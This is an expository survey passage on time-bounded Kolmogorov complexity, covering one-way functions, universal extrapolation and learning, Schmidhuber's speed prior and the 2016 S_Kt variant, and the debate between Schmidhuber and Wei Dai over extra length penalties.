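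If one-way functions exist, symmetry of information fails for K^t. The counterexample is the same as for Kt, a pair x and y = f(x) where f is one-way. If x always had a description of length O(log n) given y, we could invert f in polynomial time by trying every program that short. Symmetry holds if P = NP, so a proof that it fails for K^t would also prove P ≠ NP. Symmetry provably fails for the measures that allow exponential time. Goldberg and colleagues report a newer proof for rKt, in addition to Ronneburger's older one for Kt.

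Goldberg and colleagues study programs that may guess. The usual reason for asymmetry doesn't apply to these programs, because given y, they can guess x and check that f(x) = y. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if the programs also have shared random bits, symmetry holds up to a multiple of log n for most pairs that any fast sampler produces. Symmetry probably doesn't hold for all pairs, because symmetry for the nondeterministic version of Kt would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to one of its lower levels, which few theorists expect. So for typical pairs, the asymmetry under a time limit seems to come from the time needed to search, since it disappears when programs can guess.

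### Infinite sequences

Under a time limit, how briefly a sequence can be described also need not match how well it can be predicted. The description rate of an infinite sequence is the number of bits per symbol that programs need to describe its first n symbols, at the lengths where they do best. Dimension measures predictability by how fast a gambler's money can grow by betting on each next bit at fair odds. If the gambler can at best reach 2^((1−s)n) after n bits, at infinitely many n, the sequence has dimension s. The dimension is 1 if nobody can win and 0 if the gambler can predict every bit. With no time limit, and with betting strategies that need only be approximable from below, the description rate always equals the dimension.

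If one-way functions exist, compressibility and predictability can differ when both are limited to polynomial time. A pseudorandom sequence can have short, fast descriptions even though no fast gambler can make money on it. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) shows that the polynomial-time description rate still equals the number of bits per symbol that a fast program must read from some other sequence to reproduce the original. So the rate remains a good measure of compression, but not of predictability.

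*Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025) shows that the gambler can profit from every short description that a fast program can use, if given the extra power to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Before each bet, the gambler counts how many short, fast programs agree with the sequence so far and continue with a 0, and how many continue with a 1, then bets accordingly. The dimension for such gamblers is therefore never above the polynomial-time description rate.

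## One-way functions and the difficulty of time-bounded prediction

Computing K^t by trying every program takes exponential time. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that no fast method works for nearly all strings. The result holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is a fixed positive number.

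Computing K^t is mildly hard if, for some polynomial p, every randomized polynomial-time algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on a random n-bit string x, for all large enough n. The required failure rate is small because most strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that ignores x and always answers n is within about ten bits of K^t(x) for more than 99.9% of strings. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, even estimating K^t to within a fixed multiple of log n is mildly hard, so no fast algorithm can do much better than this trivial one.

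The theorem covers every polynomial limit above (1 + ε)n, so if K^t is mildly hard under a limit of n², it is also mildly hard under n^10. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) adds that the exact statement assumes Liu and Pass's conventions for the universal machine.

### The two directions of the proof

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function f that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Computing f is easy. Inverting it on a pair (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z within t(n) steps. Anyone who could invert f could find K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ... until an inversion succeeded.

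A counting argument shows that an inverter that fails rarely enough on the outputs of f also fails on few random n-bit strings. Every n-bit string z has a program of at most n + c bits, where c is a constant, so a random input to f produces z together with the length K^t(z) with probability at least 2^−n divided by a constant multiple of n. So if K^t is mildly hard, every fast algorithm fails to invert f on a noticeable fraction of its outputs. Andrew Yao proved that such a weakly one-way function can be turned into a full one by applying it to many independent inputs at once, so that an attacker has to invert all the outputs.

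For the other direction, suppose one-way functions exist, which implies that pseudorandom generators do too. As with Kt, an algorithm that computed K^t for every string could distinguish a generator's output from random bits. Researchers had already used this argument to show that K^t is hard in the worst case, but it doesn't work against an algorithm that sometimes makes mistakes. A generator that stretches 1,000 bits to 2,000 produces at most one in 2^1000 of all 2,000-bit strings, so the algorithm could be wrong about every string the generator produces and still have a negligible error rate.

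Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a multiple of log n bits to the seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. If it adds 8 log n bits to a 1,000-bit seed, its output has about 1,080 bits, and its outputs make up roughly one in n^8 strings of that length. An algorithm with a low enough error rate must be correct on many of these outputs, and would compute that they compress by almost 80 bits, apart from a constant. Fewer than one in a million random strings compress by more than 20. Liu and Pass couldn't build exactly this generator from every one-way function, but they built one that has both properties on a polynomial fraction of its seeds, which is enough for the proof.

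### What the theorem leaves open about worst cases

Worst-case hardness of K^t might not be enough for one-way functions. Every fast algorithm could fail on a few strings of each length, even if one of them computes K^t correctly on all the others. K^t would then be hard only in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on random instances.

In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara showed that if K^t is hard even to approximate in the worst case, then it is also hard on average for errorless algorithms, which may answer "don't know" on a few strings but must never be wrong. Liu and Pass need a stronger condition, hardness against algorithms that may be wrong. They illustrate the difference with random logical formulas that have 1,000 clauses for every variable. Almost none of these formulas has a solution, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is almost always right. No known fast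 algorithm does as well without ever being wrong.

A similar gap exists throughout the polynomial hierarchy. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in the worst case in 2^O(n/log n) steps, which is only slightly better than brute force. By the equivalences in the previous section, improving this to polynomial time would require proving that a fast algorithm for telling simple strings from complex ones when the two time limits are far apart yields one for when they are close together. Goldberg and colleagues construct an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that any program can call, under which the task is easy when the limits are far apart and hard when they are close. Any proof must therefore use a method that fails when programs can call such subroutines, which rules out many standard methods.

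### Extrapolation and inversion

One-way functions, if they exist, also make prediction hard. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied universal extrapolation, the task of continuing the output of any fast randomized program. The extrapolator is given the beginning of an output and must produce a random continuation, with roughly the same probabilities as the program itself. They found that this is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

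If f is one-way, a fast program can produce output that is hard to predict. The program picks a random string r, prints f(r) and then prints r. Any algorithm that could continue the output after f(r) would invert f.

For the other half, consider the function that maps the program's coin flips to the beginning of its output. This function is easy to compute, so if there are no one-way functions, some fast algorithm inverts it. Running the program on the recovered flips then gives a continuation. But if the algorithm recovers an arbitrary sequence of flips that fits the output, the prediction can have the wrong probabilities. Suppose four sequences fit, and three of them continue with a 1 and one with a 0. The next bit should be 1 with probability 3/4, but an algorithm that always finds the sequence continuing with a 0 would lead us to always predict 0.

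The definition in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) excludes this failure. It requires the recovered flips and the output to have almost the same joint distribution as the original flips and the output. By Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem, if one-way functions do not exist, even this stronger kind of inversion is possible, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Liu and Pass point out that universal extrapolation is therefore infeasible exactly when K^t is mildly hard on average.

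### Learning when one-way functions do not exist

An extrapolator of this kind can depend on the program whose output it continues, while Solomonoff wanted to predict sequences from unknown sources. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that this was also possible, but gave no details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied them by extrapolating the output of the universal machine. For a time limit t, the machine runs for t steps with t coin flips as its program. Its output follows the time-bounded universal distribution Q^t, a time-limited version of the Solomonoff prior. The quantity −log Q^t(x) is essentially pK^t(x).

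Suppose a fast random procedure picks a hidden state of s bits, and in every round a fast program prints a sample and updates the state. A learner sees the samples but not the state or the program. In a fraction 1 − δ of the rounds, it must produce a next sample whose distribution is within ε of the true one. A fast learner that works for every such process exists if and only if one-way functions do not exist, and it needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds.

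This number comes from an argument also used for Solomonoff's predictor. Q^t assigns the observed sequence at least about 2^−s times its true probability, so the total error is at most about s bits of relative entropy, which measures the extra bits needed to encode data with the wrong distribution. Over m rounds, the average error is s/m. A distribution that is off by ε has a relative entropy of at least order ε², so the error can exceed ε in at most a fraction s/(mε²) of the rounds, up to a constant. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, we need about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants. An earlier learner by Naor and Rothblum needed on the order of s/(ε⁴δ²) rounds, or 100 million for the same values, and worked only if the process was known.

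Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which problems in NP are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. It is usually considered the worst possible case, since it has neither fast algorithms for NP nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning". Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they do, no fast learner works for all fast processes, though many particular processes remain predictable.

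Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, replaced the randomly chosen hidden state with any s-bit program, even one that no fast procedure would pick. To do this, they need the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can approximate the time-bounded complexity of every string, not just most.

Without any unproven assumption, they also prove that fast next-bit prediction to within any constant error is possible exactly for sequences that can be compressed block by block. We cut the sequence into short blocks and describe each with a fast program that can read the earlier blocks but not the programs used for them. The total length of these programs must differ from the sequence's entropy by at most a small fraction of the sequence's length. A million-bit pseudorandom string can be described as a whole in under 300 bits, but without the seed,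 each 20-bit block still takes about 20 bits to describe, so the total is about a million bits. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time predictors, one of which succeeds whenever any fast predictor does.

### Learning labels under an unknown process

Some kinds of learning don't require predicting the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that predicts labels. A process P* generates T data points, and each point may depend on the earlier ones in any way. In each round, the learner receives the next point, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. The labels come from a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best function in a given class F would have made. We assume for now that the true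 function belongs to F, so the regret is the number of mistakes.

The VC dimension of F, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number d for which functions in F can label some set of d points in all 2^d ways. Thresholds on a line, which assign 1 to everything above a cut-off and 0 to everything below it, have a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but it can't label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. When the points are independent draws from one distribution, the learnable classes are exactly those with a finite VC dimension, and the number of mistakes grows only as d log T.

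When points depend on earlier ones, even thresholds can be unlearnable. Suppose a cut-off between 0 and 1 has random binary digits, and each new point is the midpoint of the interval that must contain the cut-off, given the labels so far. Each label is then random, and any learner gets about half of them wrong. But a process that generates T such points has to contain about T digits of the cut-off, so a short program can't generate many of them.

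Voitovych and colleagues prove that a single algorithm can learn any class of fixed VC dimension d under every process that some program can sample within a given polynomial time p(T). The algorithm must know p, and it needs a subroutine that finds a function in F to fit given labels. It runs in time polynomial in T^d and p(T), and its expected regret is at most a constant times

d log T + d · 2^(K^p(P*) + 2 log K^p(P*)),

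where K^p(P*) is the length of the shortest program that samples from P* in time p.

The first term bounds the mistakes a learner would make with independent points. The second bounds the additional mistakes that come from not knowing the process. It doesn't grow with T, but it is exponential in the length of the program, like the constant factor in Levin's search, to which Voitovych and colleagues compare their algorithm. For a 10-bit program it is about 100,000 · d, and for a 100-bit program more than 10^34 · d. Since a learner can't make more than T mistakes, the bound for the 100-bit program is uninformative unless T exceeds 10^34. Another algorithm reduces the second term to d · K^p(P*), but takes time exponential in T.

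The algorithm gets its information about likely data from a simulator, which generates complete sample sequences. The simulator, which resembles Q^t, picks a random program, runs it on coin flips for the permitted time and prints the result. If a program of K bits samples P*, the simulator picks it with probability at least about 2^−(K + 2 log K), where the extra 2 log K bits mark the program's end. Any sequence is therefore at most M times as likely under P* as under the simulator, where M is about 2^(K + 2 log K).

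The algorithm takes N points from simulated sequences, lists every labeling that functions in F can give them, and fits a function to each labeling. A class of VC dimension d produces at most about N^d of the 2^N possible labelings. On simulated data, some function on the resulting list disagrees with the true one on only about a fraction d/N of the points, and on the real data the expected disagreement is at most M times larger. In each round, the algorithm predicts with a function drawn at random from the list and reduces the weight of functions that have made mistakes. It makes about d log N more mistakes than the best function on the list. With N = T, the total is about d log T + dM, as in the bound.

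Several negative results show how much depends on the simulator. M limits the ratio of probabilities for every sequence. If instead we know only that the relative entropy between P* and the simulator is at most D, then for some classes, a learner with N sample sequences makes at least on the order of D · T/log N mistakes over T rounds. With a million rounds, D = 1 and a trillion samples, this lower bound is about 25,000 mistakes, ignoring constants, and squaring the number of samples only halves it.

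An exact simulator has limits too. If the learner can access F only through a fitting subroutine, its running time must grow exponentially with d. If the true function lies outside F, no finite number of samples is enough even for thresholds, because the regret can grow in proportion to T. With independent data, by contrast, the same classes are learnable whether or not they contain the true function.

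### Sampling and conditional sampling

A simulator that can also continue a sequence from any given beginning removes both limits. With these conditional samples, an algorithm by Voitovych and colleagues runs in time polynomial in T and works even if the true function is outside F. Its regret is at most of order √(dT(1 + D)). It again relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function in F. Voitovych and colleagues also construct fast conditional simulators for some physical models, including linear systems with random noise and unknown coefficients.

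If one-way functions exist, the universal distribution has no fast conditional simulator of this kind. To draw a whole sequence from it, we only need a random program and some coin flips. To continue a given beginning, we could draw whole sequences until one starts the same way, but if the beginning has a probability of 2^−100, this takes about 2^100 attempts. A fast general method would solve the universal extrapolation problem, and so could be used to invert one-way functions.

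A fast learner can predict the labels of data points even when it can't predict the points themselves. Suppose the points come from a pseudorandom generator. No fast algorithm can forecast the next point, but the learner doesn't have to, because it receives each point before labeling it. Solomonoff's predictor, however, needs the probability of each next symbol given the earlier ones. We can sample efficiently from a time-limited version of its prior, but computing the predictions still appears infeasible. The same obstacle applies to any time-limited prior that has to predict every fast process, however good its loss bounds are.

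### Quantum sources

Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026), in *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States*, study the same question for sources that emit quantum systems, which may be entangled with one another. The learner receives the measurement results from the earlier systems and one copy of those systems in their post-measurement state. It must reproduce the next result and the next system, including their correlations with the past. As in the classical case, on the order of s/(ε²δ) rounds are enough with unlimited computation, regardless of how many qubits each system contains.

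When computation is limited, the obstacle is the one-way puzzle, which Khurana and Tomer introduced in 2024. A fast quantum program can generate a puzzle together with an answer, but no fast quantum program can find a valid answer from the puzzle alone. The definition doesn't limit how long checking an answer can take. If one-way puzzles exist, no fast quantum learner can do the full task on average. Hiroka and colleagues prove the converse only for learners whose data and predictions are all measurement results.

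A preprint by Saberikamarposhti (2026), *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need*, gives a partial quantum counterpart to the Liu–Pass theorem. One-way puzzles exist if and only if it is hard to tell low-complexity strings from high-complexity ones, on average over the output of some fast quantum program. Complexity here is measured by a quantum version of pK^t with a limit of about 2^(n/2) steps. The equivalence for polynomial limits depends on a coding theorem that is still a conjecture. The classical proof lets the receiver rerun a sampler on the coin flips that produced the string, but a quantum sampler has no such record to reuse.

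## Speed priors: Schmidhuber's proposal and the 2016 variant

A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs but has no time limit, unlike a time-limited prior such as Q^t, which ignores every program that runs past its limit. Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2000 as a prior over possible histories of the universe.

Schmidhuber objected that the Solomonoff prior M can give high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, because M depends only on program length. He also assumed that a deterministic computation produces our universe's entire history. This is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities be computable and allows the data to be random. Whoever runs the computation, whom Schmidhuber calls a "Great Programmer", presumably has limited resources and is less likely to use a lot of them than a little. In Serious Science's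 lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber compares this with the files on an ordinary computer, most of which take microseconds to compute, while a few take hours and very few take days.

Schmidhuber postulated that the total prior probability of everything that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t is inversely proportional to t. Histories that take more than a million steps to compute therefore share about a millionth of the probability.

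The most efficient method, in his sense, is FAST, the version of Levin's search that runs all programs in phases and prints whatever they compute. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives phase i the weight 2^(−i):

S_Fast(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) Σ_p 2^(−l(p)),

where the inner sum runs over the programs p that print something beginning with x in phase i. As with M, the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another one on the list.

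### Drawing a history with coin tosses

Schmidhuber also describes a randomized program, GUESS, that prints something beginning with x with probability S_Fast(x), up to a constant factor. It works as follows:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set the time allowance to 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever the machine asks for the next bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and halve the allowance.
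3. Stop when the total number of steps exceeds the allowance.

Suppose a 10-bit program needs 1,024 steps. GUESS halves the step allowance for each of the ten bits, so the allowance must start at 2^20 steps or more. This happens if the first heads comes on toss 20 or later, which has probability 2^−19. The coin then supplies the right ten bits with probability 2^−10, so the program finishes with probability 2^−29, or about one in 537 million. Under M, the same program has a weight of one in 1,024.

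Every run of GUESS eventually stops, but its expected running time is infinite. An allowance of 2^i has probability 2^−i, so each value of i can add about one step to the average, and there are infinitely many values. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives a version that starts with an allowance of one step. Each time the allowance runs out, it tosses a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping on tails.

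Schmidhuber had already used a nearly identical search to find the weights of small neural networks. The programs were in an assembler-like language, and he capped their running times. He reports that on several toy problems, the resulting networks generalized far better than those trained with traditional learning algorithms.

### The weight of a single program

The calculation for the 10-bit program works for any other. A program of l bits that takes t steps first finishes in about phase l + log t, which has a weight of 2^(−l)/t. Within the phase, the program gets another factor of 2^(−l). It also finishes in every later phase, but these together only double its contribution. Filan and colleagues therefore show that, up to a constant factor,

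S_Fast(x) = Σ_p 2^(−2l(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print something beginning with x.

Adding one bit to a program therefore divides its weight by four, while doubling its running time only halves the weight. The extra bit halves the weight once because a coin flip has to produce it, and again because it halves the program's time allowance.

S_Fast penalizes program length more heavily, relative to running time, than Kt does. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps and a 10-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps both have a Kt cost of 30. S_Fast gives the first a weight of 2^−50 and the second a weight of 2^−40, so the slower program gets 1,024 times the weight of the faster one.

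Suppose that some program of l bits prints the first n bits of an infinite sequence within f(n) steps, and that g(n) grows faster than f(n). Schmidhuber proved that as n increases, the programs that take at least g(n) steps contribute a vanishing share of S_Fast. Together they contribute at most about 1/g(n), while the l-bit program alone contributes 2^(−2l)/f(n). The ratio of the first contribution to the second is at most 2^(2l) · f(n)/g(n), which goes to zero because l stays fixed.

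But the factor 2^(2l) can delay this for a very long time. For example, a 100-bit program might take n² steps to print a sequence that a 10-bit program prints in n³ steps. Their weights are 2^−200/n² and 2^−20/n³, so the slower program has more weight until n reaches 2^180, or about 10^54 bits. Schmidhuber concludes that we should predict the continuation y with the lowest Kt(xy), but his theorem supports this advice only for very long observations.

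### Predictions about physics

If our universe is a sample from S_Fast, its history continues into the next phase of FAST with probability at most 1/2. Schmidhuber infers that the universe will last 2^n times its present age with probability at most 2^−n. For a universe about 13.8 billion years old, the chance of reaching about 14 trillion years (n = 10) is at most one in 1,024.

The inference assumes that computing time grows in proportion to the universe's age, and Schmidhuber notes that it fails if early states were much harder to compute than later ones. He also accepts that nobody can verify the prediction. When the universe was one second old, the same reasoning would have given it at most one chance in about 4 × 10^17 of reaching its present age.

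S_Fast also makes true randomness improbable. Schmidhuber predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom generator determines when a neutron decays, which physicists treat as random. The generator may link the decays of neutrons that are far apart, and similar patterns should appear in measurements on entangled particles. He expects the generator to be simple but not trivial, because a universe with too obvious a pattern might not produce observers.

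Schmidhuber suggests looking for the generator with a search like Levin's, but lists several obstacles. Like the digits of pi, the generator's output may look random to anyone who doesn't suspect the rule. Missing observations can hide even a simple pattern, and the laws of physics may keep observers from seeing the state of the computation. There is also no upper bound on how long the search could take. Finding the generator would strongly confirm the prediction, though failing to find it would be only weak evidence against it. If the generator were as good as those used in cryptography, no feasible test could tell its output from real randomness.

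The prediction about quantum computing is easier to test. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) predicted that large-scale quantum computation "won't work well". Writing down a general state of 300 qubits on a classical computer takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90. A universe that contains large quantum computers would therefore seem slow to compute, so S_Fast would give it a low probability.

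In the lecture, Schmidhuber allows that adiabatic quantum computers and machines that simulate quantum systems may work, and limits his prediction to universal machines that could break cryptographic codes. It isn't clear why simulation should be exempt, since a machine that simulated molecules no classical computer could simulate would create the same difficulty for a classical computer running the universe.

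Experiments have made the prediction seem less likely to hold than it did in 2002. In 2024, Google reported that its Willow chip made fewer errors when it spread each logical qubit over more physical ones, as a large machine would have to do. But Willow has only about 100 physical qubits, and Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take just under a million. A working machine of that size would be strong evidence against S_Fast as a prior for our universe, at least if we define the prior on a classical computer.

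We could instead define a speed prior on a quantum computer, which would remove the prediction. *Efficient Induction*, an online essay about priors restricted to small circuits, proposes this kind of change. It says that restricting the prior to small classical circuits is almost certainly wrong, because physics is quantum, but that using quantum circuits avoids the problem.

### The objection on the Everything list

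Schmidhuber announced his paper in *on formally describable universes and measures*, a post to the Everything mailing list on 6 December 2000. In *ANNOUNCE* (1998), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had invited people to join the list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist.

In a message of 17 December, an objector pointed out that an incompressible n-bit string has a probability of about 2^−n under the other priors in the paper, but only about 2^−2n under S_Fast. The objector wrote that a prior might reasonably favor strings that are fast to compute, but that there was no reason for it to make random strings so much less likely. The archived copy of the message in Schmidhuber's reply of 18 December omits the sender's name. The sender was evidently Dai, because Dai (2000) answered the reply later that day, writing as the person who had raised the objection and repeating that "each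 new bit of information should cost a factor of 2, not 4".

Schmidhuber replied that pseudorandomness was not unique to S_Fast. The other priors also give vanishing probability to any particular truly random universe, and S_Fast adds only that the pseudorandom generator must be fast. An infinite random string would take uncountable resources to compute, which he considered meaningless.

Dai answered that this overlooked the number of random universes. Each has a tiny probability under the other priors, but their total probability is not small. Dai compared two kinds of program that begin with the laws of physics. One kind reads random events directly from the rest of the input, and the other uses the rest of the input to run a pseudorandom generator. The programs that read random events directly probably need slightly less code, so M favors them as a group, whereas S_Fast favors those that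 use the generator.

Suppose that the laws take a bits, the generator adds 1,000 bits of code and a 256-bit seed, and the history contains n random bits. Ignoring running times for now, the 2^n programs that read random bits have a total weight of 2^−a under M, however large n is. The programs with the generator have a total weight of 2^−(a + 1,000), which is smaller by a factor of 2^1,000.

Under S_Fast, each program that reads random bits has weight 2^−2(a + n), so their total weight, 2^−(2a + n), shrinks as the history gets longer. The total for the generator stays at 2^−(2a + 2,256). Once the history contains more than 2,256 random bits, S_Fast gives the generator more weight than true randomness. Dai considered this counterintuitive, since it would make it possible in theory to compute the entire history of the universe from a single tea leaf.

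The disagreement is about which computing time to count. FAST tries every program, so it needs about 2^n steps to reach a typical random n-bit string. By Schmidhuber's postulate, all these strings together should get a probability of about 2^−n, and since there are about 2^n of them, each gets about 2^−2n, which gives the factor of 4 per bit. But a machine that copies the bits from its input to its output takes only about n steps, and Dai saw no reason to count the search time as well.

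In March 2001, Schmidhuber wrote in *Computing Randomness* that each new bit of a truly random history takes at least twice as long to compute as the entire history before it, even with FAST. This is a good reason for the extra factor only if a deterministic computer generates all histories, with no random bits from nature. The prediction about beta decay therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing is truly random.

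In a message of 19 December, a sender whom the archive also doesn't name criticized the choice of FAST. The sender imagined a computer that can duplicate itself and run both copies in parallel. Whenever a program needs another bit, one copy continues with 0 and the other with 1, so no program has to wait for the others. Such a computer could run a different algorithm, FASTER, which in phase i runs every program of up to 2^i bits for 2^i steps. The resulting prior would satisfy the postulate without making apparent randomness pseudorandom.

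Schmidhuber answered that quantum physics doesn't require such computers and that duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, which only complicate the explanation. This reply is weaker for a finite history, since any one phase needs only finitely many copies. He could have added that phase i can require as many as 2^(2^i) copies, so FASTER saves time by using an enormous amount of hardware.

### Removing the extra factor

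The weighting implied by FASTER is easy to work out. A program that takes t steps first finishes in about phase log t, which has a weight of 1/t, and its bits contribute 2^(−l). Up to a constant factor, this is the prior that Filan and colleagues defined in 2016:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^(−l(p)) / t(p, x).

Each program p has weight 2^−(l(p) + log t(p, x)), where l(p) + log t(p, x) is the quantity that Kt minimizes. An extra bit of program length now halves the weight, as Dai had wanted.

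The table compares the priors on a typical random string of 100 bits, leaving out constant factors. It assumes that the best program contains the string and prints one bit per step.

| Prior | Weight of a program | One random 100-bit string | All random 100-bit strings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−l) | 8 × 10^−31 | about 1 |
| S_Fast | 2^(−2l)/t | 6 × 10^−63 | 8 × 10^−33 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−l)/t | 8 × 10^−33 | 0.01 |

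S_Kt divides M's probability for each string by 100, the time needed to print it. S_Fast divides the result by a further 2^100.

Whether S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate depends on how the postulate is worded. The 2000 version is based on the time FAST needs. Random 100-bit strings take FAST more than 2^100 steps, so their total probability should be at most about 10^−30, but S_Kt gives them 0.01. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber instead requires the total probability of strings that no method can compute within time t to be at most inversely proportional to t.

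S_Kt meets this condition. Every program for such a string takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^(−l)/t, and the factors 2^(−l) sum to at most 1. Filan and colleagues also prove, by nearly the same argument as for S_Fast, that slow programs contribute a share of S_Kt that tends to zero. When they wrote, S_Fast and S_Kt were the only distributions they knew of with both properties.

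### How well S_Kt predicts

Before 2016, the known loss bounds for S_Fast applied only to data drawn from a similar prior, though Schmidhuber had shown that the machine producing the data could be inefficient or differ from the reference machine. Filan and colleagues wanted a bound for ordinary random sources.

They assume that a fast algorithm can compute the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. For each bit, a predictor makes a guess and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. If a wrong guess costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing, the total loss is the number of errors. Let L_n be the expected loss over n bits of an ideal predictor that knows the true source μ. Predicting with S_Kt then adds at most

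2D_n + 2√(L_n D_n),

where D_n is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)) for the first n bits x. This formula comes from earlier work by Hutter and holds for any prior. The new result is that D_n is only of order log n.

For example, if D_n is 40 after a million bits and the ideal predictor makes 100,000 errors, the predictor based on S_Kt makes at most 4,080 more. If the sequence is deterministic, the ideal predictor makes no errors and the one based on S_Kt makes at most 80. For M, D_n stays below a constant however long the sequence is, so the time penalty weakens the bound relatively little. For both priors, though, the constants depend on the source and can be large if its description is long.

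To prove that D_n is small, we need a program for x that is fast and not much longer than −log μ(x) bits. For example, if a source prints each bit independently and prints a 1 with probability 0.9, a typical 1,000-bit output has a probability of about 2^−469, so we want a program of about 469 bits.

Filan and colleagues construct the program by arithmetic coding. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible outputs, giving each a width equal to its probability. A decoder reads the program as a binary fraction and prints each bit of the output as soon as the digits so far determine it. Every interval contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so the program needs at most two extra bits, or 471 in total. The decoder computes about two probabilities for each bit of output, so it runs in polynomial time.

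The universal machine also needs a c-bit description of the decoder. If the whole computation takes n² steps, about 2^20 for this output, then S_Kt(x) is at least 2^−(471 + c + 20). This bound is 22 + c bits below the true probability. Only the 20 bits for running time grow with n, and they grow as 2 log n, so D_n is of order log n.

A heavier time penalty would also work. If we divided by t⁵ instead of t, the 20-bit penalty would become 100 bits, but it would still grow only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues note that if the prior falls below μ by a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in n, its predictions converge to those of μ. An exponential factor does not guarantee convergence. For example, the uniform distribution gives every n-bit string at least 2^−n times its true probability, whatever the source, but it always predicts 0 and 1 with equal probability, so it never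 learns.

### Why the proof fails for S_Fast

S_Fast counts the program's length twice. For the same 1,000-bit output, the decoder gives a lower bound of 2^−(942 + 2c + 20), which is 493 + 2c bits below the true probability. Each additional thousand bits of output adds about 469 bits to this gap. D_n could therefore be proportional to n, and the loss bound would then allow an error on every bit.

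This problem doesn't arise for a deterministic sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. The source gives the sequence probability 1, so the program needs no extra bits to specify the outcome, and the doubled penalty applies only to its fixed length. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Fast, like S_Kt, then makes only a logarithmic number of errors. This is the relevant case in Schmidhuber's deterministic universe, although an observer who sees only part of its history may still have to treat some events as random.

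Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast predicts random sources badly, though the failure of the proof doesn't show this. As a rough calculation, if S_Fast squares the probabilities of the 0.9 source, it weighs 1 against 0 for the next bit in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01. It then predicts a 1 with probability 0.988 instead of 0.9.

This overconfidence wouldn't matter if both kinds of error carried the same loss, because S_Fast would still guess 1. Suppose instead that wrongly guessing 1 carries a loss of 1 and wrongly guessing 0 a loss of 0.05. The ideal predictor always guesses 0 and loses 0.045 per bit on average, while a predictor that uses the 0.988 figure guesses 1 and loses 0.1. This calculation isn't a proof, because S_Fast combines many programs and their contributions may not follow this pattern exactly.

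### Computing the priors

Both priors are computable, unlike M. The table shows how long Filan and colleagues' methods take to approximate them to within any fixed percentage.

| Task | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential, 2^O(n) | doubly exponential, 2^(2^O(n)) |
| Both next bits of a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential in a power of n |
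| Every string in polynomial time | impossible | impossible |

The methods run the phases of FAST and add up the contributions until the remaining ones are negligible. For S_Fast, everything after phase k contributes at most 2^−k. A random 100-bit string has an S_Fast of about 2^−207, so computing it to within 1% takes 214 phases, or about 2^223 steps.

S_Kt takes longer to compute than S_Fast because long programs can contribute more to it. After phase k, programs of k + 1 bits could still add about 1/(k + 1), since there may be up to 2^(k+1) of them and each may take as few as k + 1 steps. The possible remainder therefore shrinks only as 1/k. For the same 100-bit string, S_Kt is about 2^−107, and the method needs about 2^114 phases, each roughly twice as long as the one before. S_Fast is much easier to compute because of its extra length penalty, which also makes it hard to defend as a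 predictor of random sources.

The priors are easier to compute along an easy sequence because they assign it larger values. If an l-bit program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, S_Fast is at least 2^(−2l)/f(n), so about 2l + log f(n) phases are enough. Prediction also requires the probability of the wrong next bit, which could be much smaller but is still at least 1 over a polynomial. This is because a short program can run the original one for n bits and then print either bit, using only about 2 log n additional bits to store n.

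S_Fast can predict such sequences in polynomial time, but with a constant factor of at least about 2^(2l), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. S_Kt takes exponential time even on these sequences, because it needs a number of phases proportional to 2^l · f(n).

### A sequence that defeats any fast version

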